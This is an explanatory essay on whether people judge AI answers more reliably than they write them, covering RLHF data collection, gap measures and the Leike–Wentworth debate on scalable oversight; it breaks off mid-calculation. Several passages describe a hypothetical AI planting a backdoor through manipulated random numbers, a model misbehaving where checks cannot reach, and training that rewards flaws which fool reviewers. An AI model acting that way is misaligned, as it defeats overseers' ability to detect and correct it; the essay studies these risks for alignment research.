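# Generating or verifying: which can human overseers of AI do more reliably?

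## What overseers do when they write, rank or check an answer

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, but this alone does not make it an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from one such model, Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and the calendar for 2009. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through further training, and for much of that training people supply the standard for a good answer.

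A model's overseers are mostly paid contractors. They can write examples of the behaviour they want (generation) or judge what the model has produced (verification). Many researchers think verification is easier. How overseers should divide their time between writing and judging depends partly on how far, and on which tasks, this is true of them.

### One request, several jobs

Suppose a patient gives an AI a twelve-page leaflet for a blood-thinning tablet and asks for a summary of under 150 words. The leaflet gives the dose, explains what to do about a missed tablet, lists the signs of internal bleeding and warns against taking ibuprofen.

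An overseer can read the leaflet and write the summary as a demonstration, an answer for the model to imitate. For InstructGPT, an early assistant, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through a screening test and trained on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). At Meta, annotators wrote both the request and the reply (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *LLAMA 2*). One example is a rhyming poem on the first ten chemical elements. The team stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and turned to collecting comparisons.

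An overseer can also repair a draft. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) split this job between two groups of annotators. One group wrote two to ten sentences of feedback on a model's answer, and the other edited the answer to match. For the leaflet, the first annotator might note that the summary omits ibuprofen, and the second would add a sentence about it. Wang and colleagues did not send an answer for editing if most annotators had rated it perfectly helpful, since there was nothing to improve, or not helpful at all, since it needed rewriting from scratch.

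An overseer can also write a rubric, a list of criteria such as mentioning ibuprofen, staying under 150 words and adding nothing that is not in the leaflet. Demonstrations, edited answers and rubrics are all targets that humans write before the model makes the attempt that training will measure against them.

The remaining jobs start from the model's own answers. In a comparison, the overseer states which of two or more answers is better. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers to rank from best to worst. Touvron and colleagues showed two, forced a choice, and asked how strong the preference was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a procedure in which three to five people judge each pair independently. The researchers keep the three judgements that agree most closely, and discard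 the pair if even those three differ widely. This removes careless outliers but not errors that all the annotators share. If they all overlook the missing ibuprofen warning, their judgements agree and the pair stays in the dataset.

When overseers score answers, they judge one at a time. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rate each answer from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether it gives harmful advice. Under their guidelines for final evaluations, a truthful summary uses only information from the input. To apply that rule, an overseer has to check the summary against the input, because an invented detail may read as smoothly as a real one.

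Finally, the overseer can write a critique, a statement of a specific flaw: "the summary leaves out the warning against ibuprofen on page four". A second person can confirm or refute it by turning to page four, which is not true of a score of 5 out of 7. (AI systems can write critiques too, and may help people find flaws that way.)

### How each job becomes training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce demonstrations. For a request x and a human-written answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to reduce

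loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the next token of the human answer. If the demonstration reads "Do not take ibuprofen" and the model gives "ibuprofen" a probability of 5% at that point, training raises the figure. Touvron and colleagues counted only the answer's tokens in the loss and left out the request's. The formula gives the word "not" no more weight than any other token, although dropping it would reverse the advice.

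Edited answers and critiques can also serve as demonstrations. Wang and colleagues trained one model to write feedback as their annotators had, and another to produce the edited answer from a draft and its feedback. The editing model often just copied the draft. They suggest this happened because human editors keep most of the original wording, so a model that copies everything already predicts most tokens correctly. To address this, they added comparisons between good edits and bad or missing ones, which gave the model examples of what to avoid that demonstrations lack.

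Comparisons enter training through a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, r, for an answer. The standard recipe assumes the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose a reward model gives summary A a score of 2.0 and summary B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the overseer's actual choice. If the overseer chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the overseer chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the two scores to make that choice more probable. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 such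 pairs, which is one reason to ask people to rank several at once.

The InstructGPT reward models predicted the preferences of the contractors who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, slightly more often than the models agreed with them.

Adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, because only the differences between scores matter. A comparison therefore doesn't show whether the better answer is good. Lambert makes the same point about data collection, where the chosen answer has to be better than the alternatives but need not be correct. If both summaries omit ibuprofen, the overseer may choose the one with nicer prose. A score or a yes-or-no flag could record that both fail, but Lambert says the common practice is to train on relative rankings and keep ratings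 as supplementary data.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the language model, which has normally already been through SFT. The language model answers a request, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model limits how much training can exploit errors in the scores. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, without any human labels. People's judgements, including their mistakes, reach the final model only through the reward model. If overseers regularly preferred fluent summaries and didn't notice when warnings were missing, RLHF would make fluent summaries without warnings more common.

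### Three claims in one phrase

The usual reason why comparisons work so well, which Lambert gives, is that humans and AI judges find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. The short version, "verification is easier than generation", combines three claims, and some of them can be true when others are false.

One claim is that checking an answer takes less time, money or skill than producing one of equal quality. A second is that people check accurately enough for others to rely on their verdicts, which above all means that they rarely approve wrong or bad answers. A third is that a model trained on people's judgements turns out better than one trained on their demonstrations.

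An overseer might need twenty minutes to write a leaflet summary and forget a vital warning one time in ten. The same person might need four minutes to judge a model's draft, and one in ten of the drafts they approve might lack a vital warning. Even if half the drafts failed the check, each approved summary would take eight minutes instead of twenty, at the same quality. Checking would therefore save time, but it would not be accurate enough, at least for patients on blood thinners, who should not have to accept a missing warning in one summary out of ten.

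Checking an answer is sometimes no easier than writing one. Suppose the patient asks only for the maximum daily dose and the model replies "one tablet". An overseer can check this with near-perfect accuracy by finding the right line in the leaflet, but finding that line is also all it takes to answer the question.

RLHF makes some of the model's existing answers more likely than others, so Lambert treats a strong starting model as a requirement. Suppose overseers can compare a model's summaries quickly and accurately, but every summary leaves out the warnings. Their comparisons will only provide data on which of these incomplete summaries is best. A few hundred demonstrations that contain warnings would probably do more good.

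The training claim can also hold when judges are unreliable. If each overseer picks the better of two summaries only 70% of the time, one overseer's judgment is too unreliable for a decision about a patient's safety. But if their errors are independent, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time, and a reward model fitted to many thousands of comparisons averages out errors in much the same way. If most overseers make the same mistake, however, more data only reinforces it in the reward model. Lambert's book offers the rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, though it also lists several biases, including preferences for long answers and flattery.

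Lambert puts the cost of a single human comparison in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that of an AI judgement at less than a cent. These figures matter for choosing between human and machine judges. Comparing the cost of judging with that of writing would also require the price of a demonstration of equal quality.

The claim about training does not follow from the claim about judges' time either. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examine why passing human preferences through a reward model produces the best results, even though this step can lose information and cannot add any. Of the explanations they examined, they found most support for the one that on some tasks, the rule for recognising a good answer is simpler than the rule for producing it. A reward model then learns the simpler rule easily from comparisons,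 and reinforcement learning needs to search only among models that are optimal by some simple rule. This explanation depends on how easy the rule is to learn, not on how long a human judge takes.

### Whose gap, and how to measure it

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well, or how easily, a person or model can produce good answers and recognise them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, object that researchers speak of "the" gap in very different settings, and sort the uses into three classes. Factual gaps resemble the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. Computational gaps arise where finding a solution takes more work than testing one. Aesthetic gaps appear where people recognise great prose that they could not write. The leaflet summary has a factual part (the dose) and an aesthetic one (whether a worried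 patient can follow it), and the same overseer may have a wide gap on one and none on the other.

To measure the gap between how well people write answers and how well they judge them, researchers would have the same people do both on the same tasks, then compare times or success rates. Raw success rates can mislead because guessing succeeds far more often in judging than in writing. If only one summary in ten is bad, someone who approves everything is right 90% of the time but catches no bad summaries. An overseer who writes a sound summary 60% of the time and gives the right verdict 85% of the time may therefore not be better at judging than at writing. When Davidson and colleagues test models, they correct for this by subtracting the accuracy of a judge who always returns the more likely verdict, and the same correction makes sense for people.

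A common way to measure the gap between generation and verification in models uses repeated sampling. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026), a model answers each problem K times and a verifier, such as a reward model, picks one answer. Pass@K is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the K. The gap is Pass@K minus the share of problems on which the verifier picks a correct answer. Suppose a model answers 100 problems ten times each, producing at least one correct answer on 80 of them, and the verifier picks a correct answer on 62. The gap is 18 percentage points, because the verifier picked a wrong answer on 18 problems that had a correct one.

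Confusingly, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the same name to something close to the opposite: the improvement in a model's average performance when verification filters or reweights its answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) likewise counts the gap as positive when selecting among several answers beats answering once. If the model in the example gets 50 problems right with a single answer, a better verifier moves the two measures in opposite directions:

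| | Ordinary verifier | Better verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a correct answer among ten | 80 | 80 |
| Problems where the verifier picks a correct one | 62 | 70 |
| Gap as missed answers (Saad-Falcon and colleagues) | 18 | 10 |
| Gap as gain from selection (in the sense of Song and colleagues) | 12 | 20 |

A "large gap" therefore indicates a poor verifier in one literature and a good one in the other. Self-checking also does not always produce a gain. Song and colleagues found that nearly all their self-checking methods produced none on mathematics problems for small models such as Llama-2 7B, although these models could solve some of the problems.

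A selection rule can miss correct answers for more than one reason. In an experiment reported in *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote up to 500 programs per task, and a selection rule, CodeT, chose among them using model-written tests. On the benchmark LiveCodeBench, CodeT found a correct program for 26.3% of tasks, but a better rule could have used the same test results to find one for up to 34.0%. Elsewhere, most clearly on BigCodeBench, correct and incorrect programs often behaved identically on the tests, so no rule could have used the results to distinguish them.

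All these measures of a model's gap require an answer key, since somebody has to know which of the 500 programs are correct. The leaflet summary has no key, so an overseer has to decide which summaries count as correct. If overseers tend not to notice when a warning is missing, the measurement will tend to count summaries without it as correct.

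## The case that judging an answer is easier than producing one

Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) when he wrote *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). One of his five reasons for optimism was that evaluation is easier than generation. He calls this a very general principle and thinks it holds for alignment research too. If so, researchers can get more done by judging AI systems' research than by doing their own, even if the systems are somewhat worse at research than the researchers are.

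Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, holds a similar view. Wentworth (2024) reports in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that Christiano has sometimes summarised it as "verification is easier than generation", but suspects that he believes the stronger claim that checking solutions is generally easy. A commenter who appears to be Christiano was more cautious when discussing Leike's post *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). He wrote that recognising good work is far easier than producing it in mathematics, physics and computer science, but that the gap is much smaller in fields where everything rests on complicated judgements. He added that recognising good work can be difficult and still be easier than producing it.

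Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the same distinction. Wentworth had argued that most things in his house, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, have flaws he didn't notice when he bought them. Shah replied that this counts against "verification is easy", which is a completely different claim from verification being easier than generation. A refrigerator's hidden flaws would matter to the comparison only if building a better refrigerator from scratch were easier than noticing them.

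On this reading, the claim is that checking takes less effort than producing, not that it is accurate enough to rely on. Leike made a similar distinction in the 2022 discussion. In the strong version of the claim, people can tell all good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. He cares more about false acceptances than about wrongly rejected proposals. If a judge rejects half the good proposals, the model can write twice as many, but extra computing won't remove the errors that get through when a judge approves bad ones. If the strong version were true, ordinary RLHF should in principle be enough to train an AI to do alignment research. Leike thinks it is probably false and defends a weaker version, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

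### P, NP and a small puzzle

Leike's most formal evidence comes from the theory of computation. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one. Every problem in P is also in NP, but most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P (P ≠ NP).

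A standard example is 3-SAT. The puzzle is to set some variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause offers three alternatives and needs at least one of them. Here is an instance with four variables and two attempts at a solution:

| Clause | All four true | A and B true, C and D false |
|---|---|---|
| A, or B, or C | holds | holds, since A is true |
| not A, or B, or D | holds | holds, since B is true |
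| not B, or C, or not D | holds | holds, since D is false |
| not A, or not C, or not D | fails | holds, since C is false |

Checking a proposed solution to a 3-SAT puzzle takes one pass through its list of clauses. Finding a solution may mean trying many settings of the variables. Four variables have only 16 possible settings, but a hundred have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and checking any one of them still takes a single pass. A fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP. So if P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT puzzle in polynomial time, although a simple one can check any proposed solution.

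This would prove a version of Leike's claim for computers, in the worst case, as problems get larger. It wouldn't show how long a person takes to check an answer or how often they misread a clause. It also wouldn't mean that typical puzzles are hard to solve. In the example, eight of the 16 settings work, so a random guess has an even chance of being right.

Short proofs are also guaranteed only for "yes" answers. Someone who says that a large puzzle has a solution can show it, but computer scientists know of no comparably short proof that works whenever a puzzle has none. An overseer who must confirm that a program has no security hole often faces this harder case. Counting solutions is harder still, and a commenter on Wentworth's post notes that even checking a claimed count is generally believed to be hard.

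Wentworth's own objection is that NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so P ≠ NP means that verification is easier than generation among problems where verification is easy. He calls this a much less impressive claim. For example, he doesn't know how to write a formula that is true exactly when a given refrigerator is the best one for him by his long-term values. The same commenter replied that choosing a refrigerator isn't a computational problem at all, since nobody can describe a procedure that would solve it even with unlimited time. Either way, P ≠ NP would not apply. In the leaflet example, a program can check that a summary has under 150 words, but there is no such test for whether a worried patient can follow it.

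### Games, products and jobs

Leike argues that any game worth watching has to be easy to judge, so that spectators can see who is ahead, and hard to play, so that the best players stand out. Football fans look at the scoreboard, and people watching the strategy game StarCraft look at each player's units and economy.

Spectators can judge play that they couldn't produce. But by Leike's own account, the games that draw an audience are the ones that are easy to follow, so they are a favourable sample for the claim that judging is easier. They also have rules that settle who has won. Leike (2023) pointed out in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that someone evaluating chess can just look at the result and doesn't have to understand the strategy. An overseer who reads a single answer before anyone has used it is more like a spectator deciding whether a move was sound while the game is still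 going. Leike concedes in the 2022 essay that evaluating a chess position well can be difficult.

Leike next argues that comparing smartphones is much easier than building a better one, even on fuzzy qualities like how nice a phone is to hold. Buyers can also read reviews by people who have used the phone for months. He contrasts this with nutritional supplements, where a buyer would need expensive laboratory equipment to check whether a pill contains what the label promises. Low-quality products often flood such markets when there is little regulation. Shah doesn't consider this a counterexample, because a buyer who can't test a pill probably can't make a better one either.

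Leike's argument about jobs is less direct. Companies put far less effort into evaluating employees than the employees put into their work. If this evaluation were worthless, he reasons, promotions and firings would be essentially random, and companies that skipped it should be outcompeting the others. The argument supports at most that managers do better than chance. Even that isn't certain, because companies may keep performance reviews for other reasons, such as making people work harder. Managers also see months of results, while an overseer of a single answer does not. In the 2023 talk, Leike suggested that people evaluate less well in the more complicated parts of society, which he thinks partly explains why institutions fail to serve their purpose. He wasn't sure that anyone has a good way of telling which economic policies are good.

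### Peer review

Leike uses peer review as evidence that research is easier to judge than to produce. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviews take 12 hours in total, at three hours each. In an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, separate committees reviewed the same papers and agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them. Leike calls this an incredibly high rate, given that writing a paper takes about a hundred times as much effort as reviewing it.

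Part of that agreement would occur if the committees drew lots. If each accepts a share a of papers at random, both accept a paper with probability a² and both reject it with probability (1 − a)², so

chance agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

At an acceptance rate of 23%, near the conference's usual rate, chance agreement is about 65%. The observed 77% is therefore about 35% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. That figure would be 28% if the acceptance rate were 20%, and 40% if it were 26%.

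Under the same assumption, each committee accepted 23% of papers and the two disagreed on 23%, so both accepted 11.5% of all papers and each accepted a further 11.5% that the other rejected. Each committee would therefore have rejected half the papers the other accepted. If decisions were random, it would have rejected 77% of them, so reviewers do detect real differences between papers in their 12 hours, but luck still plays a large part.

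Leike also reports 94% agreement on which papers deserved an oral or spotlight presentation, which only a small minority receive. If that figure includes papers that neither committee chose, chance could explain nearly all of it. Two committees that each picked 3% of papers at random would also agree on 94% of them.

He compares the reviewers favourably with OpenAI's labellers, who agreed with each other 70–80% of the time. But two labellers choosing the better of two answers would agree 50% of the time by chance, while the committees would agree 65% of the time by chance. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers is therefore about 45% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, further than the reviewers got.

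The two committees could also agree and both be wrong. Both may favour a fashionable topic or overlook the same faulty experiment, much as several annotators may all miss the ibuprofen warning. A reviewer with three hours can't rerun months of work. Leike therefore limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, where the reviewers' verdict determines success. To learn whether reviewers can recognise true findings, researchers would need to compare the verdicts with what later turned out to be true.

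### Exceptions that Leike grants

Leike accepts that the principle fails for some tasks. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a scrambled file is an encrypted dog is very hard without the key. At the 2023 talk, an audience member mentioned digital signatures as a case where verifying is easier, since anyone can verify one but producing one without the secret key is very hard.

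Answers designed to deceive are a more serious exception for overseers. Leike imagines a malicious AI that writes code for training another model. It can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off, just by secretly manipulating the source of random numbers. An evaluator who doesn't know this is possible will miss the flaw. Leike thinks such work may still be easier to evaluate than to generate, but he doesn't claim to know.

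Leike is also unsure whether reviewing code is easier than writing it when nobody may run the code. Programmers normally learn a lot about a program by trying it out. If it might contain a trojan, a concealed malicious routine, they have to review it first, and Leike says that rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. He cites Rice's theorem, according to which no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has some property of interest. A commenter on Wentworth's post offered a more everyday explanation, that people who write code can stay within what they understand, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever someone else came up with.

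Overseers can always reject what they can't check. Suppose a model writes code that relies on a number being prime, and the model's guesses about primes are reliable but it can't provide evidence for them. Leike would reject the code, even if the guess were correct. This avoids a false acceptance, but people may have to use a much less efficient program or do the task themselves.

### If nobody could judge research

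Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to generate, a person who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone to use the solution, because others couldn't tell whether it was any good. Every developer of advanced AI would have to find a solution alone. This would hinder human research as well as any plan to hand the research to AI.

The argument shows that a great deal depends on the premise, but it doesn't show that the premise is true. In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one participant thought the opposite problem was more likely: people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, as the history of philosophy and cryptography shows. He guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning to recognise a good cipher, and people still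 couldn't prove it secure.

The commenter who appears to be Christiano answered that there is "basically no question" that recognising a good cipher is easier than generating one, even though people often make mistakes. The two are counting different kinds of effort. One includes the decades cryptographers spent learning what to look for, while the other covers only the work of judging one more cipher, which may be quick given that knowledge. An overseer in a young field can't draw on decades of such learning. Neither count addresses the worry about credulity.

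Another participant argued that human proposals may contain honest mistakes but are unlikely to have been selected for looking secure when they are not. Training a model to win reviewers' approval may select for such proposals. Success at judging colleagues' work is therefore weak evidence that people can judge such a model's work.

### Recursive reward modelling

RLHF works only as long as people can judge the answers. For harder tasks, Leike proposes recursive reward modelling, which uses AI assistants to help people judge other AI systems. It is one form of scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to let people supervise work too hard for them to judge unaided.

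People first use RLHF to train an assistant on a task they can evaluate reliably, such as pointing out bugs in code. With its help, they can evaluate something harder, such as a whole code base, and use those judgements to train another model, which may in turn help with still harder tasks. The method relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. A person might read a long program without noticing that it crashes on an empty file, but once the assistant names the line and the input, they only have to check whether that line fails on that input.

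Leike says that recursive reward modelling won't work well on tasks where evaluation isn't easier than generation. He discusses an AI that predicts in detail how a drug will act on the body but can't explain its predictions. Even with a similarly capable assistant, people couldn't tell whether the drug was safe without human trials, and those trials would miss side effects that take many years to appear. Leike doesn't expect the method to scale indefinitely, but he thinks it only has to scale far enough for people to supervise AI systems that do alignment research. Those systems could then look for better methods.

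At the higher levels, the assistant does work that people can't judge directly, so they need to know when to trust it. In the 2023 talk, Leike worried that a model might be better than its overseers at telling which level a task belongs to, and misbehave on tasks too hard for the current checks. In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) raised the related possibility that people might accidentally train an assistant to write critiques that merely sound good, then use it to train others with the same fault. Leike called this a valid concern and proposed to measure it by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing whether the oversight method catches it.

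### Leike's later statements

In the same interview, Leike said that alignment research is fundamentally easier to evaluate than to do, but that this "doesn't mean it's easy to evaluate". He repeated the comparison a year later. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) argued that training an AI on people's evaluations of alignment research should therefore produce a more capable researcher than training it on human demonstrations. He offered this claim, which the previous section discussed, as a hope. When his former team at OpenAI tested whether AI critiques helped people spot faulty code, he described the result as "a resounding 'maybe'".

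By January 2026, Leike was at Anthropic and more optimistic about alignment than ever. But Leike (2026) reported in *Alignment is not solved* that there had been little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", even though his team's scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025. He didn't really know why, but his best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques added little. He still expected researchers to be able to read and understand the work of an AI at their own level, since it falls within their expertise. He wrote that supervising systems whose actions people can no longer follow was an unsolved problem.

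In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described how copies of the company's Claude model ran their own experiments on an alignment problem with a single numerical measure of success. Posting on X in May, Leike (2026) mentioned "some good progress on scalable oversight" and commented that most alignment research is less crisp than that problem and takes "research taste" to evaluate. Anthropic similarly concluded that evaluation could become the main bottleneck for its human researchers once AI systems can propose and test ideas in bulk.

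## The case that the flaws that matter most are hard to see

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks people who delegate work often can't tell whether they got what they needed, because the serious flaws tend to be in parts they don't know how to check. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he gives "approximately-zero probability" to the view he attributes to Christiano, that checking is generally easy. He still thinks people might manage to hand most alignment work to AI, but he doesn't expect such delegation to work in most cases.

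### A program that halts

In an earlier post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth objects to citing P ≠ NP because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. He suspects that everyday experience misleads people in the same way, because work that is easy to check is also the easiest to outsource.

His example of a problem outside NP is whether a program halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and ends. But no program can decide correctly, for every program it receives, whether that program halts. The standard proof, which goes back to Alan Turing, supposes that such a checker exists. Someone could then write a program that gives the checker its own code and does the opposite of the verdict, looping forever if the verdict is "halts" and stopping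 if it is "runs forever". The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no such checker can exist.

Several commenters objected that the two jobs are unequal, because the writer needs only one program and can pick the simplest, while the checker has to handle every program anyone could send. Checking the program that prints "hello" is as trivial as writing it.

One of them proposed semiprimes, which are products of two primes, as a better example. Multiplying 101 by 103 to get 10,403 is easy, but finding those factors from 10,403 alone takes longer. With primes of several hundred digits, the multiplication is still instant, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the result on an ordinary computer. Checking becomes easy again if the writer also supplies the two primes. Another commenter similarly objected that the writer in the halting example claims that the program halts but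 supplies no proof. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification* that, within a general model of computation, finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements that someone else provides.

When a question has one right answer, checking a response also never has to take much more work than answering the question. As another commenter pointed out, the checker can ignore the submitted work, solve the problem from scratch and compare answers. This doesn't carry over to open-ended jobs. A programmer who rewrites an app from scratch still doesn't know whether the original has a security hole.

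The halting example therefore weakens only the most general form of the claim that checking takes less work than producing. It shows that the claim has exceptions and that P ≠ NP does not support it. It gives no evidence about how often overseers will meet such exceptions or how accurately they judge ordinary work.

### Sending unclear work back

The most detailed reply, apparently from Christiano, was that an overseer doesn't have to deal with every program. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and someone delivers one that is 6.0000001 inches tall. Checking it would take very precise instruments, but the overseer can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, the overseer can reject a program that halts only if it finds a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, and ask for one that obviously halts.

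This rule deals with answers that the overseer knows to be unclear. It doesn't catch an answer that looks clear and is wrong. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 80 are sound and 20 have a hidden flaw, and a reviewer sends back whatever is confusing and approves the rest. Sound programs can be confusing too, so 30 of the 80 go back. The result then depends on how many of the flawed ones are confusing:

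| | 15 of the 20 flawed programs are confusing | None of them is |
|---|---|---|
| Sound programs approved | 50 | 50 |
| Flawed programs approved | 5 | 20 |
| Share of approved programs that are flawed | 9% | 29% |

If the reviewer had approved everything, 20% of the approved work would have been flawed. The rule helps only when flawed work is confusing more often than sound work. Training a model to win approval may make flawed work less confusing, since it rewards flaws that read smoothly. Wentworth similarly answered that an adversary would look for cases that fool both his checking procedure and him.

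The two then argued about how accurate review must be for delegation to work. Wentworth wrote that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, he expects almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review. The other replied that by that standard nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegating to AI requires only a "meaningful probability" of catching fraud. That seems right if people can survive the frauds that get through, and if catching one leads them to stop using the model, but it is much less reassuring if a single fraud could be fatal.

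Software security was the hardest case for both Wentworth and his critic. Wentworth thinks that writing secure software is easier than confirming that a given program has no holes. His critic agreed about arbitrary software, because the defender has to search the whole program for a single hole that an attacker could have hidden anywhere. But confirming a hole is usually easy once someone points to it, and Leike's proposal that AI assistants look for bugs relies on this too. The critic looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. He asked for examples where they couldn't.

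Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence. He pointed to juries, which he considers wildly unreliable even though each side's lawyer can expose the flaws in the other's case. Another commenter doubted this, because jurors may also go wrong through unclear instructions or by ignoring the official criteria. The critic had a better suggestion, which was to test the question in cases where the truth eventually becomes known. For example, if Alice claims to have found a vulnerability and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking into the system.

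Alice can't settle the opposite question that way. One participant objected that an overseer could fix every bug an AI reports and still have no reason to trust it when it reports that none are left. Website owners handle a similar problem by restricting what people can submit. Raw HTML, the code behind web pages, can do harm in ways that are hard to spot, so most sites have visitors write in a simpler format that leaves less room for harm. Sites let some people submit raw HTML, relying partly on being able to fire or sue them. Overseers can't sue a model, and although they can restrict its format, doing so limits what it can do for them.

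### Flaws that buyers don't look for

In the later post Wentworth discusses shopping, which Leike had used as evidence for the other side. He expects that if he picked one of his household goods at random and researched it in depth, he would usually find flaws that he would have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them in the shop because they weren't obvious, or because he had no reason to pay attention to them. Manufacturers therefore have little incentive to fix them. In the comments he gives the example of a chair, desk and screen that hold the user's neck at an awkward angle. The user adjusts without noticing, and the neck becomes sore much later, when the cause takes some examination to find.

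Economists classify the qualities of goods and services by how easily buyers can judge them. *Information and Consumer Behavior* (Nelson, 1970) distinguished search qualities, which buyers can inspect before they buy, from experience qualities, which they discover in use. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which buyers can't cheaply judge even afterwards. One of its examples is the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased.

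A refrigerator has qualities of all these kinds. Its width is a search quality, and its hum at night is an experience quality. Whether a slightly more expensive compressor would have lasted five years longer is a credence quality, because the owner never sees the other compressor in use.

For an overseer, the length of a leaflet summary is a search quality, while whether worried patients can follow it becomes clear when they try. Security is a credence quality for most users, because a program with a security hole may work just like one without until somebody attacks it. If overseers judge answers before anyone has used them, training on their verdicts rewards the qualities they can already inspect, and improves other qualities only to the extent that they correlate with those.

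The class a quality belongs to also depends on who is looking and for how long. A security specialist might take a day to find a flaw that a customer would never find. Wentworth himself guesses that the engineers behind his household goods often know they are making trade-offs a fully informed customer would reject, and he blames their organisations. If so, a knowledgeable adviser could warn the buyer. But Darby and Karni were concerned with sellers who also give the advice, such as a mechanic who diagnoses the fault and then charges for the repair. An overseer who asks a model to explain the weaknesses of its own work is in a similar position to the mechanic's customer.

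As answers become cheaper to produce, overseers can carefully inspect a smaller share of them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, as described in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, models the cost of automating tasks as falling exponentially, while human biology limits how far the cost of verifying them can fall. If overseers receive ten times as many answers in the same working day, a quality that takes an hour to check becomes, in practice, a credence quality, which they have to take on trust.

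Wentworth doesn't count flawed products. He considers his claim very testable but laborious to test, since somebody would have to research many products in depth. One commenter who had researched pens in depth thought the claim seemed true of them. Another said that when he learns more about popular products, he mostly discovers good ideas he hadn't appreciated.

Even if Wentworth is right about the products, his argument shows that checking can be inaccurate, not that it takes much effort, as Shah objected. A commenter made the same point by saying that he can tell his pepper grinder grinds pepper, though he doesn't know how to make one. Wentworth replied that people can easily get others to supply the properties they can check, but that these don't include everything that matters to them. The argument also doesn't show that overseers would do better by writing the answers themselves, since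 a carpenter who knows nothing about necks will build a chair with the same flaws he would miss in someone else's.

### A hundred workers and a contractor

Waiting for results doesn't always expose a flaw either. Wentworth imagines being one of 100 workers who each make one part of an expensive product. The product fails unless every part is right, and the company can't repeatedly test it as a whole. He does his best on his part, but the product launches and fails. He doesn't know whether he did his job correctly, and finding out which parts failed would be a large and expensive project.

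Suppose each worker gets their part right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The product then works with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it fails, the probability that a particular worker made a mistake rises from 1% to

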